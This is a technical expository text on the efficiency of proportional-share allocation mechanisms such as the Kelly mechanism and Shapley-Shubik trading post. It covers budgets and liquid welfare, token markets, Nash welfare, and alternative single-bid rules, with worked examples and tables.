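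Liquid welfare favours agents who can pay, and an agent with no money adds nothing to it. It therefore suits a market for advertising space better than the distribution of a scarce medicine. If agent 1's budget is 2/9, which is what it bids without a budget, the bids and shares stay the same. But the best division now gives agent 1 only 2/9 of the unit and agent 2 the other 7/9, because liquid welfare doesn't count any value to agent 1 above its budget. Agent 1's equilibrium share, which was too small to maximise social welfare, is too large to maximise liquid welfare. The equilibrium achieves 83% of the best social welfare but only 64% of the best liquid welfare.

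### Kelly's mechanism with budgets

Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017) prove in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* that the Kelly mechanism's worst-case loss in liquid welfare is a factor of exactly 2 when agents know one another's valuations and budgets. They first show that in every worst case, one agent has an unlimited budget and a linear valuation, while all the others spend their entire budgets and value even a tiny share of the resource at that amount or more.

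Let the agent with unlimited money have a share x at price p. As a price anticipator, it has a slope of p/(1 − x). The others pay (1 − x)p in total, which is also what they contribute to liquid welfare. The best division leaves this contribution unchanged and gives practically the whole resource to the agent with unlimited money, so the loss factor is

[(1 − x)p + p/(1 − x)] / [(1 − x)p + x · p/(1 − x)] = 2 − x²/(1 − x + x²).

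The factor is 5/3 if that agent has half the resource, and approaches 2 as its share approaches zero. In the worst case, agents with small budgets and very high valuations buy nearly everything. They would add as much to welfare with a tiny share, while an agent who could make good use of the rest finds the price too high.

### Why no rule can do much better

Without budgets, some rules achieve full efficiency at equilibrium. Caragiannis and Voudouris prove, by comparing two games, that every rule for n agents loses a factor of at least 2 − 1/n when agents have budgets.

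In the first, all n agents value a share x at x and have unlimited money. The rule leads to some equilibrium with shares d_1, …, d_n. At least one agent, k, has a share of 1/n or less.

In the second game, agent k is the same as before, but every other agent i has the valuation d_i + x and a budget of d_i. The added constant d_i doesn't affect which bid is best. Agent i can still afford its old bid, because its share in the first game was worth d_i to it, so it paid at most d_i. The old bids are therefore still an equilibrium, with the same shares.

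Liquid welfare at this equilibrium is d_1 + … + d_n = 1, since agent k's share is worth d_k to it and every other agent adds its budget to the total. If agent k received the whole resource, it would add 1, and the others would still add their budgets even with no share. Liquid welfare would then be 1 + (1 − d_k), which is at least 2 − 1/n.

The valuations d_i + x oddly give an agent value for a share of zero, but the argument doesn't depend on this. If each valuation instead rises steeply from zero to meet the line d_i + x and then follows it, the old bids remain an equilibrium, and the better division only has to give a small share to each of the other agents. *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (2020) uses a similar pair of games for auctions of separate items, and gets the same 2 − 1/n as the number of items grows.

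Letting agents report their budgets or send long lists of numbers does not help, because the same messages would still be an equilibrium in both games. The bound also applies to the rules of Caragiannis and colleagues, which can get arbitrarily close to full efficiency when no agent has a budget.

A manager who knows the budgets could tell the two games apart, but Caragiannis and Voudouris show that the factor is still at least 4/3. Suppose two agents each have a budget of 1 and value a share x at x. One of them, say agent 1, gets at most half in equilibrium. If agent 2's valuation is changed to 1 + x, the budgets and the equilibrium stay the same. Liquid welfare is then at most 1/2 + 1, but giving everything to agent 1 would achieve 2. Whether any rule that uses known budgets can beat 2 − 1/n is an open question.

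### Rules that encourage the smaller bidder

Sujay Sanghavi and Bruce Hajek designed a rule that favours high bidders more than the Kelly mechanism does. For two agents without budgets, the new rule's loss factor is 8/7, or about 1.14, compared with about 1.21 for the Kelly mechanism. Caragiannis and Voudouris prove that when agents have budgets, the new rule's factor is 3, which is higher than the Kelly mechanism's.

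A two-agent example shows why. Suppose agent 1 has a very high valuation and spends its whole budget of 1, while agent 2 has plenty of money. Agent 2 stays out, or nearly so, if a small bid would buy a share worth no more than the bid. Under the Kelly mechanism, a very small bid of b buys a share of about b, so agent 2 stays out if it values the whole unit at no more than 1. If it values the unit at exactly 1, liquid welfare is about 1, while giving agent 1 a tiny share and agent 2 the rest could achieve 2. Under the Sanghavi-Hajek rule, the same bid buys only b/2, so agent 2 stays out even if it values the unit at 2, and liquid welfare is 1 out of a possible 3.

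This suggests a rule that gives small bidders more than their proportional share. Caragiannis and Voudouris found the best one for two agents by solving a differential equation. Let f(r) be the share of an agent who bids r when the other bids 1, for r up to 1. If both pay their bids, the loss factor in the worst case is

(1 + f′(r)) / (f(r) + f′(r)).

They required this to equal the same number β at every r. Together with the conditions f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1/2, this gives

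f(r) = (1 − e^(−βr/(β−1))) / β, with β ≈ 1.792.

The rule is called E2-PYS, where PYS stands for "pay your signal". No other rule for two agents does better if agents pay their bids and each extra unit of money buys less of the resource than the one before.

| Rule for two agents | Share of the lower bidder when bids are 2 and 1 | Share per unit of money for a very small bid against a bid of 1 | Loss factor with budgets |
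|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghavi-Hajek | 25% | 0.50 | 3 |
| Kelly | 33% | 1.00 | 2 |
| E2-PYS | 38% | 1.26 | 1.79 |

In each row, the loss factor is 1 plus the inverse of the number in the third column. That number can't be much higher than 1.26, because two agents who bid the same amount must get half each, and a rule that gives too much for very small bids has too little left for larger ones.

Caragiannis and Voudouris reduce the factor to about 1.529, close to the minimum of 1.5 for two agents, with another rule in which each agent pays the ratio of its own bid to the other's. It is hard to imagine using this rule in practice, because the two payments always multiply to 1, so one agent must pay at least 1 in whatever currency they use. If neither agent values the unit that highly, there is no equilibrium in which both bid, which is the only case the 1.529 calculation covers.

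### Budgets and uncertainty together

The exact loss with budgets is unknown when bids are random. Syrgkanis and Tardos showed that social welfare at equilibrium is at least 26.8% of the best liquid welfare. This guarantee is weak because value beyond an agent's budget counts toward social welfare but not toward liquid welfare. In their earlier article, Caragiannis and Voudouris used liquid welfare on both sides and proved a factor of 2.78 for a single resource. Christodoulou and colleagues improved this to 2.618, which is 1 plus the golden ratio. Their bound holds for coarse correlated equilibria with any number of resources and subadditive valuations, and for Bayesian equilibria with one resource and concave valuations. The factor is 2 for definite bids, so the exact factor for random bids lies between 2 and 2.618.

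Budgets complicate these proofs because an agent may not be able to afford its alternative bid. Christodoulou and colleagues scale the bid down and leave out resources on which the others' bids are too high, so that it always fits the budget. They need the alternative bid only for agents whose value is below their budget, because each agent's value counts only up to its budget and the other agents have already reached that limit.

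When shares are random, the budget cap can also be applied in two ways: to an agent's average value, or to its value in each outcome before averaging. If an agent with a budget of 1 gets a value of 2 half of the time and nothing otherwise, it counts for 1 under the first definition and 1/2 under the second. The bounds above all use the first definition. Caragiannis and Voudouris consider the second more natural, but could not prove any guarantee for it.

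Kroll and colleagues recently found exact factors for coarse correlated equilibria in many other auctions with budgets. In an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid, budgets raise the factor from 2 to 3. Everyone also pays their bid in the Kelly mechanism, but its factor with budgets is at most 2.618, so sharing the resource in proportion to bids gives some protection against efficiency loss that a winner-take-all rule does not.

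Software now places many of the bids in online advertising. *Efficiency of Proportional Mechanisms in Online Auto-Bidding Advertising* (Nguyen, 2026) finds that the proportional mechanism loses a factor of exactly 2 in liquid welfare there too. Changing the payments reduces the factor to 1 plus a term proportional to 1/(n − 1), which seems to contradict the minimum of 2 − 1/n. The results may differ because the bidders have different goals. The proof of 2 − 1/n requires agents who maximise value minus payment, because only their bids stay the same when a constant is added to their valuations. Kroll and colleagues note that advertising software may instead maximise value alone, within limits on total spending and on the return per dollar. Adding a constant to such a bidder's valuation raises its return per dollar and so permits higher bids.

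## What if bids are paid in tokens that have no other use?

Tokens that buy nothing outside the mechanism are worthless if unspent, so agents bid their whole budgets and decide only how to divide them among the resources. Such budgets are common. Cole and Tao note in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) that large organisations often treat a budget as money to spend in full. Any agent in this game can secure a fair share of every resource, but total welfare can fall far below the three quarters of the optimum that the Kelly mechanism guarantees.

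### The trading post

In Shapley and Shubik's trading post, agent i has a budget of B_i tokens and bids b_ij of them on resource j. Its share of that resource is

x_ij = b_ij / (b_1j + b_2j + … + b_nj).

The sum of the bids on resource j acts as its price p_j. Each agent's payoff is the value of its shares, with nothing subtracted for the tokens.

If there is only one resource, the two agents who value a share x at x and x/2 get half each when their budgets are equal. With several resources, the cost of a bid is whatever the same tokens could have bought elsewhere. Suppose agent i has a linear valuation and values the whole of resource j at w_ij. One more token on that resource is worth w_ij · (1 − x_ij)/p_j to it, just as one more dollar would be under the Kelly mechanism. The agent stops moving tokens around when

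w_ij · (1 − x_ij)/p_j = λ_i on every resource it bids on, and w_ij/p_j ≤ λ_i on the others.

Under the Kelly mechanism, λ_i is 1 for every agent, because each values a dollar at one dollar. With tokens, λ_i differs between agents and depends on all the bids, so maximising one concave function for all agents together no longer finds the equilibrium.

Feldman, Lai and Zhang show in *The Proportional-Share Allocation Market for Computational Resources* that money is a limiting case of tokens. They add an enormous extra resource and an agent with an enormous budget who wants only that resource. Everyone else can then spend spare tokens on it at a nearly constant price, which gives each token a fixed value again.

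### When no equilibrium exists

Suppose agent 1 wants only machine 1, while agent 2 values machines 1 and 2 equally. Like a lone bidder under the Kelly mechanism, agent 2 wants to win machine 2 with the smallest positive bid, but no such bid exists. So there is no equilibrium, even if agents can randomize their bids.

Feldman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if valuations are linear and at least two agents want each resource. They use the method Johari and Tsitsiklis used for networks, adding a tiny imaginary bid on every resource and shrinking it to zero. The total of the real bids on each resource stays above a fixed positive amount as the imaginary bid shrinks, so the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. If only one agent wants a resource, the manager can give it to that agent.

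### Securing a fair share by copying

An agent who knows the total bids on each resource can guarantee itself a fair share. Let D_j be the others' total bid on resource j, and let B be the sum of all budgets. The others spend B − B_i altogether. Agent i copies their pattern of spending on a smaller scale:

b_ij = B_i · D_j / (B − B_i).

These bids add up to B_i, and on every resource they win the share

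b_ij / (b_ij + D_j) = B_i / B.

With equal budgets, copying gives the agent 1/n of everything. If the agent's valuation is concave, that share is worth at least 1/n of its value for the whole. At equilibrium the agent does at least as well as it would by copying, so every equilibrium meets the fair-share guarantee. Brânzei and colleagues prove that, with unequal budgets, an agent with a tenth of the tokens gets at least a tenth of its value for everything.

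The argument doesn't assume that the others are behaving sensibly. Whatever they do, copying works as long as they bid something on every resource.

### Two agents with opposite preferences

Feldman and colleagues give each agent one token and still scale values so that all the resources together are worth 1 to each agent. Suppose agent 1 values machine 1 at α and machine 2 at 1 − α, where α is at least 1/2, and agent 2 values machine 1 at 1 − α and machine 2 at α. Welfare is highest, at 2α, when each agent gets its favourite machine.

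In one equilibrium, each agent bids α on its favourite machine and 1 − α on the other. It receives shares of α and 1 − α, and welfare is 2 − 4α(1 − α). The ratio of this welfare to the maximum possible is lowest, at 82.8%, when α is about 0.71.

When α is above about 0.854, two more equilibria appear. The table shows all three for α = 0.9, where the best possible welfare is 1.8.

| Agent 1's bids on machines 1, 2 | Agent 2's bids on machines 1, 2 | Value to agents 1, 2 | Welfare |
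|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.58, 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 0.46, 0.54 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.58 | 1.50 |

In the second row, agent 1 spends almost nothing on machine 2, so agent 2 gets 98% of it for less than half a token. Agent 2 has no better use for its remaining tokens, so it bids them on machine 1, which it hardly values. Agent 1 then needs nearly its whole token to keep its share of machine 1, which leaves little for machine 2. If agent 2 were bidding money, it might have kept the remainder instead of bidding it on machine 1.

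The equilibrium conditions make welfare exactly 1.5 in all these lopsided equilibria, whatever the value of α. As α approaches 1, the best possible welfare approaches 2, so the ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible falls towards three quarters. Feldman and colleagues prove that the ratio never falls below three quarters for two agents with linear valuations, even with many machines. They show that merging two machines into one can only lower equilibrium welfare. Merging all the machines that agent 1 values more than agent 2 does into one machine, and all the others into a second, leaves the best possible welfare unchanged, so they only need to check the case with two machines.

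Zhang also obtains 3/4 for a single resource in *The efficiency and fairness of a fixed budget resource allocation game*. With one resource, equal budgets force an equal split, which can waste value if valuations are curved. For example, if one agent has a linear valuation and the other needs only a tiny share to be fully satisfied, the equal split yields a total value of 1.5 when nearly 2 is possible.

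### Why many agents can lose most of the welfare

With n agents, equilibrium welfare can fall to on the order of 1/√n of the best possible. Feldman and colleagues give an example with k machines, k specialists who each want a different machine and nothing else, and k² generalists who value all machines equally. The best division gives each specialist its machine, for a total welfare of k.

At equilibrium, each specialist bids its whole token on its machine, and each generalist spreads its token evenly. Every machine receives k tokens from generalists and one from its specialist, so the specialist gets only 1/(k + 1) of it. Total welfare is 2k/(k + 1), which is less than 2. With 10 machines and 110 agents, it is 1.82 out of a possible 10. Zhang proves that the loss is never of a worse order than this.

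The fair-share guarantee, not strategic bidding, causes the loss in this example. A generalist's fair share is worth 1/n to it, and it values every machine equally, so it needs 1/n of the total capacity. The k² generalists together need k/(k + 1) of the capacity, which leaves the specialists with what they get at equilibrium, so no division that meets the guarantee has higher welfare. A manager who wants the other 82% of the welfare has to leave some agents with less than their fair share.

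The sum of values also depends on the assumption that everyone values all the machines together at 1. Without that assumption, the loss has no limit. If a specialist's work is worth a hundred times as much as a generalist's, the bids don't reflect the difference, because both have the same number of tokens.

### Inequality without much envy

Agents with equal budgets can end up with very unequal values. One agent may want a machine that hardly interests anyone else and get nearly all of it, while the other n − 1 agents compete for the remaining machines and each get about 1/n of the value they would get from having every machine. The others don't envy the first agent, because they have little use for its machine.

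With two agents and linear valuations, neither agent can envy the other. Each gets at least half of its value for everything, so the other's shares are worth at most half to it. With more agents, some envy can occur, but Zhang proves that at every equilibrium, an agent values its own shares at least 82.8% as much as any other agent's.

Price takers with equal budgets would not envy each other. Any agent could buy any other agent's shares at the going prices, so it would have bought them if it preferred them. A price anticipator, however, knows it can't buy those shares at the going prices, because its own bids would raise the prices.

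### What happened in simulations

Feldman and colleagues simulated 100 machines and between 5 and 250 users with equal budgets, who took turns choosing their best reply to the others' bids. If user i values machine j at w_ij and the others bid a total of y_j on it, the user's best reply is to bid so that the total on each machine is proportional to √(w_ij · y_j), leaving out machines where this would require a negative bid. For example, a user who values two machines at 0.9 and 0.1, and faces bids of 0.1 and 0.9, bids 0.9 and 0.1, which raises both totals to 1.

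One set of simulations drew the users' values for the machines independently from a uniform distribution and scaled them to add up to 1. In the other, each user had random needs for three kinds of resource, such as processing, memory and bandwidth, and each machine had random strengths in the same three. A user's value for a machine depended on how well its strengths matched the user's needs, so users tended to like the same machines.

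| | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Welfare as a fraction of the best | about 0.90 |
| Lowest user's value as a fraction of the highest | at least 0.65 |
| Value of own shares relative to the most envied shares | at least 0.97 |
| Rounds until no user's value changed by more than 0.001 | at most 5 |

Welfare was about 50% higher in the first set and about 30% higher in the second than when users bid in proportion to their values. The division with the highest welfare left some users with nothing.

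The results are encouraging for a cluster whose users resemble the simulated ones, but the first set of simulations could not have produced a severe loss. The fair-share guarantee keeps welfare at 1 or above. With independent uniform values, even the user who values a machine most values it at only about twice the average, so the best possible welfare is about 2, and welfare could hardly have fallen below half of that. This distribution almost never produces specialists who want only one machine out of a hundred.

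Feldman and colleagues also limited the number of machines that each user could use at once. With a limit of 5, bids failed to settle when there were between 20 and 40 users. With a limit of 20, they failed to settle when there were between 5 and 10 users. In these ranges, each machine had between one and two competitors on average. Feldman and colleagues suggest that users then compete directly, so when one changes a bid, another has to make a large change in response. Total welfare still stayed high, though fairness suffered when the limit was 5.

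### Bids that go round in circles

Best replies can also cycle without any such limit. In an example by Feldman and colleagues, two agents with one token each have strongly opposed preferences, and two others with tiny budgets each want a different machine. Suppose agent 1 values machine 1 at 0.99 and machine 2 at 0.01, agent 2 has the opposite values, and each tiny budget is a hundred-millionth of a token.

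| Who has just moved | Agent 1's bids on machines 1, 2 | Agent 2's bids on machines 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Agent 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 1, 0 | 0.998, 0.002 |
| Agent 1 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.998, 0.002 |
| Agent 2 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.099, 0.901 |
| Agent 1 | 1, 0 | 0.099, 0.901 |

When agent 1 leaves machine 2, agent 2 can hold nearly all of it with 0.002 tokens, so it moves the rest of its tokens to machine 1. Agent 1 can then take more than three quarters of machine 2 for 0.007 tokens. Agent 2 moves tokens back to machine 2, agent 1 leaves again, and the last four rows repeat forever. But if the two small agents have 0.0001 tokens each, the bids settle. The cycle requires the total bids on a machine to fall almost to zero whenever one agent leaves it, which is unlikely in a market with many bidders.

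### Nash welfare

The equilibrium among the specialists and generalists does, however, have the highest possible Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the agents' values. Leaving a generalist with nothing would reduce this measure to zero, however much the specialists gained. Brânzei and colleagues prove that the trading post achieves at least half of the best Nash welfare when valuations are concave and at least two agents want each resource.

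Their proof is short. Take equal budgets of one token, and let x* be the division with the highest Nash welfare. Suppose agent i drops its equilibrium bids and buys its shares in x*, all scaled down by the smallest factor β_i that its token allows. On each resource, the new total is at most the old price plus agent i's new bid. Since the agent's payments add up to one token,

β_i ≤ 1 + (the cost of its shares in x* at the equilibrium prices).

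The prices add up to n tokens and x* allocates each resource only once, so the agents' costs add up to n. The β_i therefore average at most 2, even if any below 1 are replaced by 1. By concavity, the scaled-down shares are worth at least 1/β_i of what agent i gets in x*, and the agent's equilibrium shares are worth at least as much as the scaled-down ones. The geometric mean of the β_i is at most their average, so Nash welfare falls by a factor of at most 2.

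The worst example that Brânzei and colleagues found has a factor of 1.445, and it depends on leftover tokens having no other use. About 37% of the agents each want only one resource. Each of the other agents gets its favourite resource for very few tokens and spends the rest on the first group's resources, which it barely values. This leaves each agent in the first group with only 37% of the resource it wants.

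### Resources needed in fixed ratios

Under private information, agents who need several resources together can lose nearly everything in the Kelly mechanism. With tokens and full information, the trading post works best for such agents. If each agent needs the resources in fixed ratios, such as two units of memory for every processor, an equilibrium, if one exists, has the highest possible Nash welfare. A price anticipator normally bids less on resources where it holds a large share and moves the tokens elsewhere. An agent with fixed ratios has no reason to do this, since it would end up with too little of one resource and a useless surplus of another.

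However, an equilibrium exists only if every resource is scarce. Suppose agent 1 needs equal amounts of two resources, and agent 2 needs nine units of the first for every unit of the second. If they split the first resource equally, together they need only about 56% of the second. Both then want to cut their bids on the second resource, and they can do so forever without reaching zero. Brânzei and colleagues add a small minimum bid, which restores an equilibrium and brings Nash welfare as close to its maximum as the manager likes.

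Plaut (2019), in *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation*, removes this small loss for network links. Agents may mark a link as wanted with a special bid that uses no tokens. If nobody spends tokens on the link, all the agents who marked it get as much as they can use, but if their total use exceeds the link's capacity, they lose everything they have on every link. This penalty never applies at equilibrium, and Nash welfare is the highest possible. Plaut also changes the budget rule so that an agent's bids, each raised to some power, must sum to at most 1. By choosing the power, the manager can reach any criterion in Mo and Walrand's family that lies strictly between total traffic and max-min fairness.

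### Reporting valuations instead of spending tokens

Agents could instead report their valuations and leave the spending to the manager. In the Fisher market mechanism, the manager takes the reports as true and computes prices at which agents with these valuations and budgets would together demand exactly what is available. For the valuations that Brânzei and colleagues consider, the resulting division maximises Nash welfare if everyone is honest.

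Agents can have a reason to misreport their values. Suppose agent 1 wants only resource 1, and agent 2 values each of two resources at 0.5. If both report honestly, agent 1 gets resource 1 and agent 2 gets resource 2. If agent 2 instead reports almost no value for resource 2, the computed price of that resource falls to nearly zero. Agent 2 still gets all of it and can also afford almost half of resource 1. Agent 2's value rises from 0.5 to almost 0.75, while agent 1's falls from 1 to just over 0.5.

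With linear valuations, Nash welfare falls by a factor of at most 2 in both mechanisms. The mechanisms differ sharply when agents need resources in fixed ratios. Suppose ten agents each want a different one of ten resources and nothing else. In the Fisher market mechanism, it is an equilibrium for all ten to report that they need equal amounts of everything. Each then gets a tenth of every resource, and so a tenth of the value they would get if everyone reported honestly.

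No agent can get a larger share by being the only one to tell the truth. If agent 1 reports that it wants only resource 1, that resource becomes the only scarce one. The manager then spends everyone's tokens on it, so agent 1 still gets a tenth. In the trading post, the others' tokens stay where they put them. If they spread their tokens evenly, they have a total of 0.9 tokens on resource 1, and agent 1 gets 1/1.9 of it, or about 53%, by bidding its whole token there.

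Brânzei and colleagues conclude that, in general, direct spending limits how much any agent can influence the outcome. An agent can change the price of a resource only by spending tokens on it, whereas a false report can change the prices of resources the agent spends nothing on. Another rule, the partial allocation mechanism, makes honest reporting every agent's best policy, but only by leaving some of the resources unused.

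### Do large markets help?

A single agent among thousands has little influence on computed prices. Cole and Tao measure the size of a market by L, the total of all budgets divided by the largest one, which equals n if budgets are equal. They prove that false reports in the Fisher market mechanism reduce welfare by a factor of at most

e^(m/L),

where m is the number of resources. With 10 resources and 1,000 equal agents, the loss is at most about 1%. With 100 resources and 150 agents, the factor is 1.95, so the guarantee is weak unless agents far outnumber resources. The proof rests on the fact that one agent's report can shift each price by no more than the largest budget.

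The result requires that doubling an agent's shares doubles its value, and that raising the price of one resource never reduces demand for another. Agents that need resources in fixed ratios violate the second condition, and Cole and Tao note that the loss can then be a factor of m or more in markets of any size.

Cole and Tao also compare the equilibrium with the outcome of honest reports rather than with the best possible welfare, which they consider too demanding a benchmark because there may be no prices that lead to it. In the example with specialists and generalists, no prices would persuade the generalists to leave the machines to the specialists, because the generalists' tokens are worthless elsewhere. *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* (2024) finds losses of a similar square-root order for the trading post, both in total welfare and in the welfare of the worst-off, while the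 loss in Nash welfare remains a small constant.

Plaut notes that the trading post's equilibria approach the outcome with price takers as the number of agents grows without limit. This removes the loss from strategic bidding, but the specialists gain nothing, because price takers would divide the machines in the same way.

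## Can another rule that asks for one number waste less?

The Kelly mechanism guarantees only three quarters of the best possible welfare when agents bid money and anticipate their effect on the price. Other rules in which each agent submits a single number do better, and some reach full efficiency at equilibrium. Most of them charge agents different prices per unit, but in 2026 Caragiannis and colleagues found a family of rules that charge everyone the same price and can make the worst-case loss as small as the manager likes.

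### When nothing beats three quarters

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, proved that the Kelly mechanism is the best of a class of rules. In the Kelly mechanism, an agent that bids b demands b/p units at price p. The other rules replace b/p with another formula D(p, b), which the manager fixes in advance, and still charge everyone the price at which total demand equals supply. The theorem has five main conditions, each of which excludes some rules.

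| Condition | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|
| All agents pay the same price per unit | The VCG mechanism |
| An agent's demand at a given price depends only on its own number | A rule that subtracts part of the other agents' bids from each bid |
| Demand changes smoothly with the number and the price, and exactly one price clears the market | An auction in which a slightly higher bid wins everything |
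| A price anticipator's payoff is concave in its number, for every concave valuation | A rule under which each extra unit of bid costs less than the last |
| At any price, an agent can demand any amount by choosing the right number | A rule that caps every agent at half the resource |

Smoothness also prevents an agent from encoding its whole valuation in one number, for instance by interleaving the digits of many numbers. Without smoothness, asking for one number would not limit how much an agent could report.

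The proof considers two extreme agents. One has such a steep valuation that it cares almost only about its share, so its payoff can be concave only if the share is concave in the bid. The other has such a flat valuation that it cares almost only about its payment, so the payment must be convex in the bid. In a very large market, where no agent can move the price p, the payment is p times the share. The share must then be both concave and convex in the bid, and so a straight line. Every rule in the class therefore makes shares proportional to bids, and the rules differ only in the price they set for a given sum of bids.

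Take the rules whose price is the sum of the bids raised to a power a. A price anticipator stops buying where

v_i'(x_i) = p · (1 + a · x_i/(1 − x_i)).

With a = 1 this is the condition for the Kelly mechanism. When a is higher, the price reacts more strongly to each bid, so large agents hold back more. Johari derived the guaranteed fraction for these rules, and his formula simplifies to

(1 + 2√a) / (1 + √a)².

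This is 0.75 for a = 1, 0.66 for a = 2 and 0.56 for a = 4. Values of a below 1 would give more than 0.75, but they violate the concavity condition. An agent who bids alone gets the whole resource and pays its bid to the power a, and this payment is convex only if a is at least 1.

Rajiv Maheswaran and Tamer Basar studied a different class of rules, which keep proportional shares but charge each agent some convex function of its own bid. They found that the best such function is again the bid itself.

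### Changing the shares

The Sanghavi-Hajek rule, which favours high bidders more than the Kelly mechanism does, also charges agents their bids. With two agents, as Caragiannis and Voudouris describe the rule,

share of the lower bidder = (lower bid) / (2 × higher bid),

and the higher bidder gets the rest. Take again the two agents who value a share x at x and x/2. If agent 2 is the lower bidder, one more dollar brings it a share of 1/(2b_1), which is worth 1/(4b_1) to it. At equilibrium this must equal one dollar, so b_1 = 1/4. One more dollar brings agent 1 a share of b_2/(2b_1²), which must also be worth one dollar, so b_2 = 1/8. Agent 1 gets three quarters of the unit, and welfare is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, compared with 5/6 under the Kelly mechanism.

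If agent 2's slope is s instead of 1/2, the same steps give a welfare of

1 − s(1 − s)/2,

which is lowest at s = 1/2. The example is therefore the rule's worst case for two agents with linear valuations, and the loss factor is 8/7. Sanghavi and Hajek proved that no rule under which agents pay their bids can have a lower one.

For any number of agents, with M as the highest bid, the share of agent i is

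x_i = (b_i/M) · ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − t · b_j/M) dt.

The formula is easier to understand as a lottery. Each agent draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1/b_i, and its share is the probability that its draw is the lowest. If the draws instead followed an exponential distribution with mean 1/b_i, the shares would be Kelly's. For more than two agents, numerical experiments suggest that the loss is only slightly above 8/7.

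The rule doesn't contradict the theorem of Johari and Tsitsiklis because it doesn't charge every agent the same price per unit. In the example, agent 1 pays 1/3 per unit and agent 2 pays 1/2. The rule loses its advantage over the Kelly mechanism when agents have budgets.

### Changing the payments

Maheswaran and Basar also found a rule that keeps proportional shares and loses nothing at equilibrium. If B is the total of the other agents' bids, agent i pays

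B · ∫₀^{b_i} h(t + B)/(t + B)² dt,

where h is an increasing function that the manager chooses. With h(z) = z, the payment is B · ln(1 + b_i/B).

One more unit of bid raises the payment by B · h(S)/S², where S is the sum of all the bids. It raises the agent's share by B/S². Dividing the first by the second shows that an extra slice costs h(S) per unit, so each agent buys until

v_i'(x_i) = h(S).

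The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so all agents who hold some of the resource have equal slopes, which is the condition for the best division.

An agent pays as if it had raised its bid gradually from zero. As the sum of the bids rises from B to S, the agent buys each slice at the price h gives at that moment. Earlier slices keep their earlier prices, so large agents have no reason to hold back as they do under the Kelly mechanism.

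The same feature makes agents pay different average prices per unit. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value a share x at 2√x and √x, and h(z) = z. They bid 0.89 and 0.22 and get the efficient shares, 0.8 and 0.2. Because agent 2 bids only 0.22, agent 1's slices cost between 0.22 and 1.12 per unit, while agent 2's cost between 0.89 and 1.12. Agent 1 pays about 0.45 per unit on average and agent 2 about 1.00, more than twice as much. This discount for larger buyers also gives small agents a reason to merge.

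### VCG with one number

In the example with valuations x and x/2, the VCG mechanism gives agent 1 the whole unit and charges it 1/2, the value agent 2 would have got from the unit. Agent 2 pays nothing because its presence doesn't change how much agent 1 receives.

Honest reporting is optimal for each agent. Agent i pays the total reported value the others could have had without it, minus the total they get with it. The first amount doesn't depend on agent i's report, so agent i's payoff is its own value plus the others' reported value, minus a constant. The manager picks the division that maximises the sum of reported values, so by reporting its true value, agent i gets the division that maximises its own payoff.

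Sichao Yang and Bruce Hajek, and independently Johari and Tsitsiklis, adapted this idea to bids of one number. The manager chooses a family of made-up valuations, such as b · log x, and each agent's number selects one of them. The manager then computes the best division for the selected valuations and charges VCG payments based on them.

An agent usually can't report honestly, because its true valuation is not in the family. But it can choose a number so that its reported valuation has the same slope as its true one at the share it expects to receive. If every agent does this at the best division, the manager's calculation returns that division, and no agent can gain by changing its number. An efficient equilibrium therefore always exists. Unlike in the full VCG mechanism, however, an agent has no bid that is best whatever the others do, because the slope it needs to match depends on its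 share, which depends on the other bids.

If the made-up valuation is b · log x, this rule is the same as Maheswaran and Basar's with h(z) = z. Kelly's network problem uses the same made-up valuations. The Kelly mechanism charges every agent the same price per unit, equal to the slope of the made-up valuations at the solution, while Maheswaran and Basar charge each agent for the loss it causes the others, calculated from the others' bids.

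Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the result to networks and other convex sets of possible divisions, as long as each agent cares about a single quantity, such as its total data rate.

### Equilibria that rest on a bluff

These rules can have bad equilibria as well as good ones. Suppose agent 2 in the linear example bids 1 under the rule of Maheswaran and Basar with h(z) = z. Any share would then cost agent 1 at least 1 per unit, which is all it is worth to agent 1, so agent 1 bids 0. Agent 2 gets everything and pays nothing because nobody else bids. Neither agent can gain by changing its bid, but welfare is 1/2 instead of 1. If agent 2 valued the unit at 0.01, the same bids would still be an equilibrium, and welfare would be 0.01.

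The full VCG mechanism has such equilibria too, but they are less worrying because an agent facing a bluff can always report honestly and be no worse off than if it gave way, whatever the others do. Agents that can report only one number have no such safe choice.

The manager can prevent bluffs by entering a tiny bid of its own. Agent 2 then has to pay for what it holds, and at a total of 1 its last slices cost twice what they are worth to it. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that bluffs are also impossible if at least two agents value their first tiny slice at an unlimited price per unit, as with the valuations 2√x and √x. Both agents then always hold something, so neither can deter the other from bidding. On a network, bluffs are impossible if all agents have such valuations and every link has two agents who use only that link. Caragiannis and colleagues list the rule of Maheswaran and Basar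 as efficient even in its worst equilibrium, but this is true only with a safeguard of this type.

Johari and Tsitsiklis find that whether agents do better when they can send more than one number depends on the payments.

| | Each agent sends one number | Each agent sends a whole function |
|---|---|---|
| One price for all | 3/4 guaranteed (Kelly) | Nothing guaranteed |
| A separate price for each agent | An efficient equilibrium exists | Honest reporting is optimal and efficient (VCG) |

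If agents can submit any demand curves and all pay the same price, almost any division can be an equilibrium. An agent can submit a curve that makes the price jump as soon as anyone else asks for more, so the others have no reason to ask. Restricting agents to one number prevents this. Johari and Tsitsiklis left open what happens between these extremes, for instance with two price levels.

### Steeper competition at a uniform price

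The rules of Caragiannis and colleagues belong in the top left corner of this table, yet they beat 3/4. For some a between 0 and 1,

x_i = b_i^(1/a) / (b_1^(1/a) + … + b_n^(1/a)),

and everyone pays the same price per unit,

p = (b_1^(1/a) + … + b_n^(1/a))^a.

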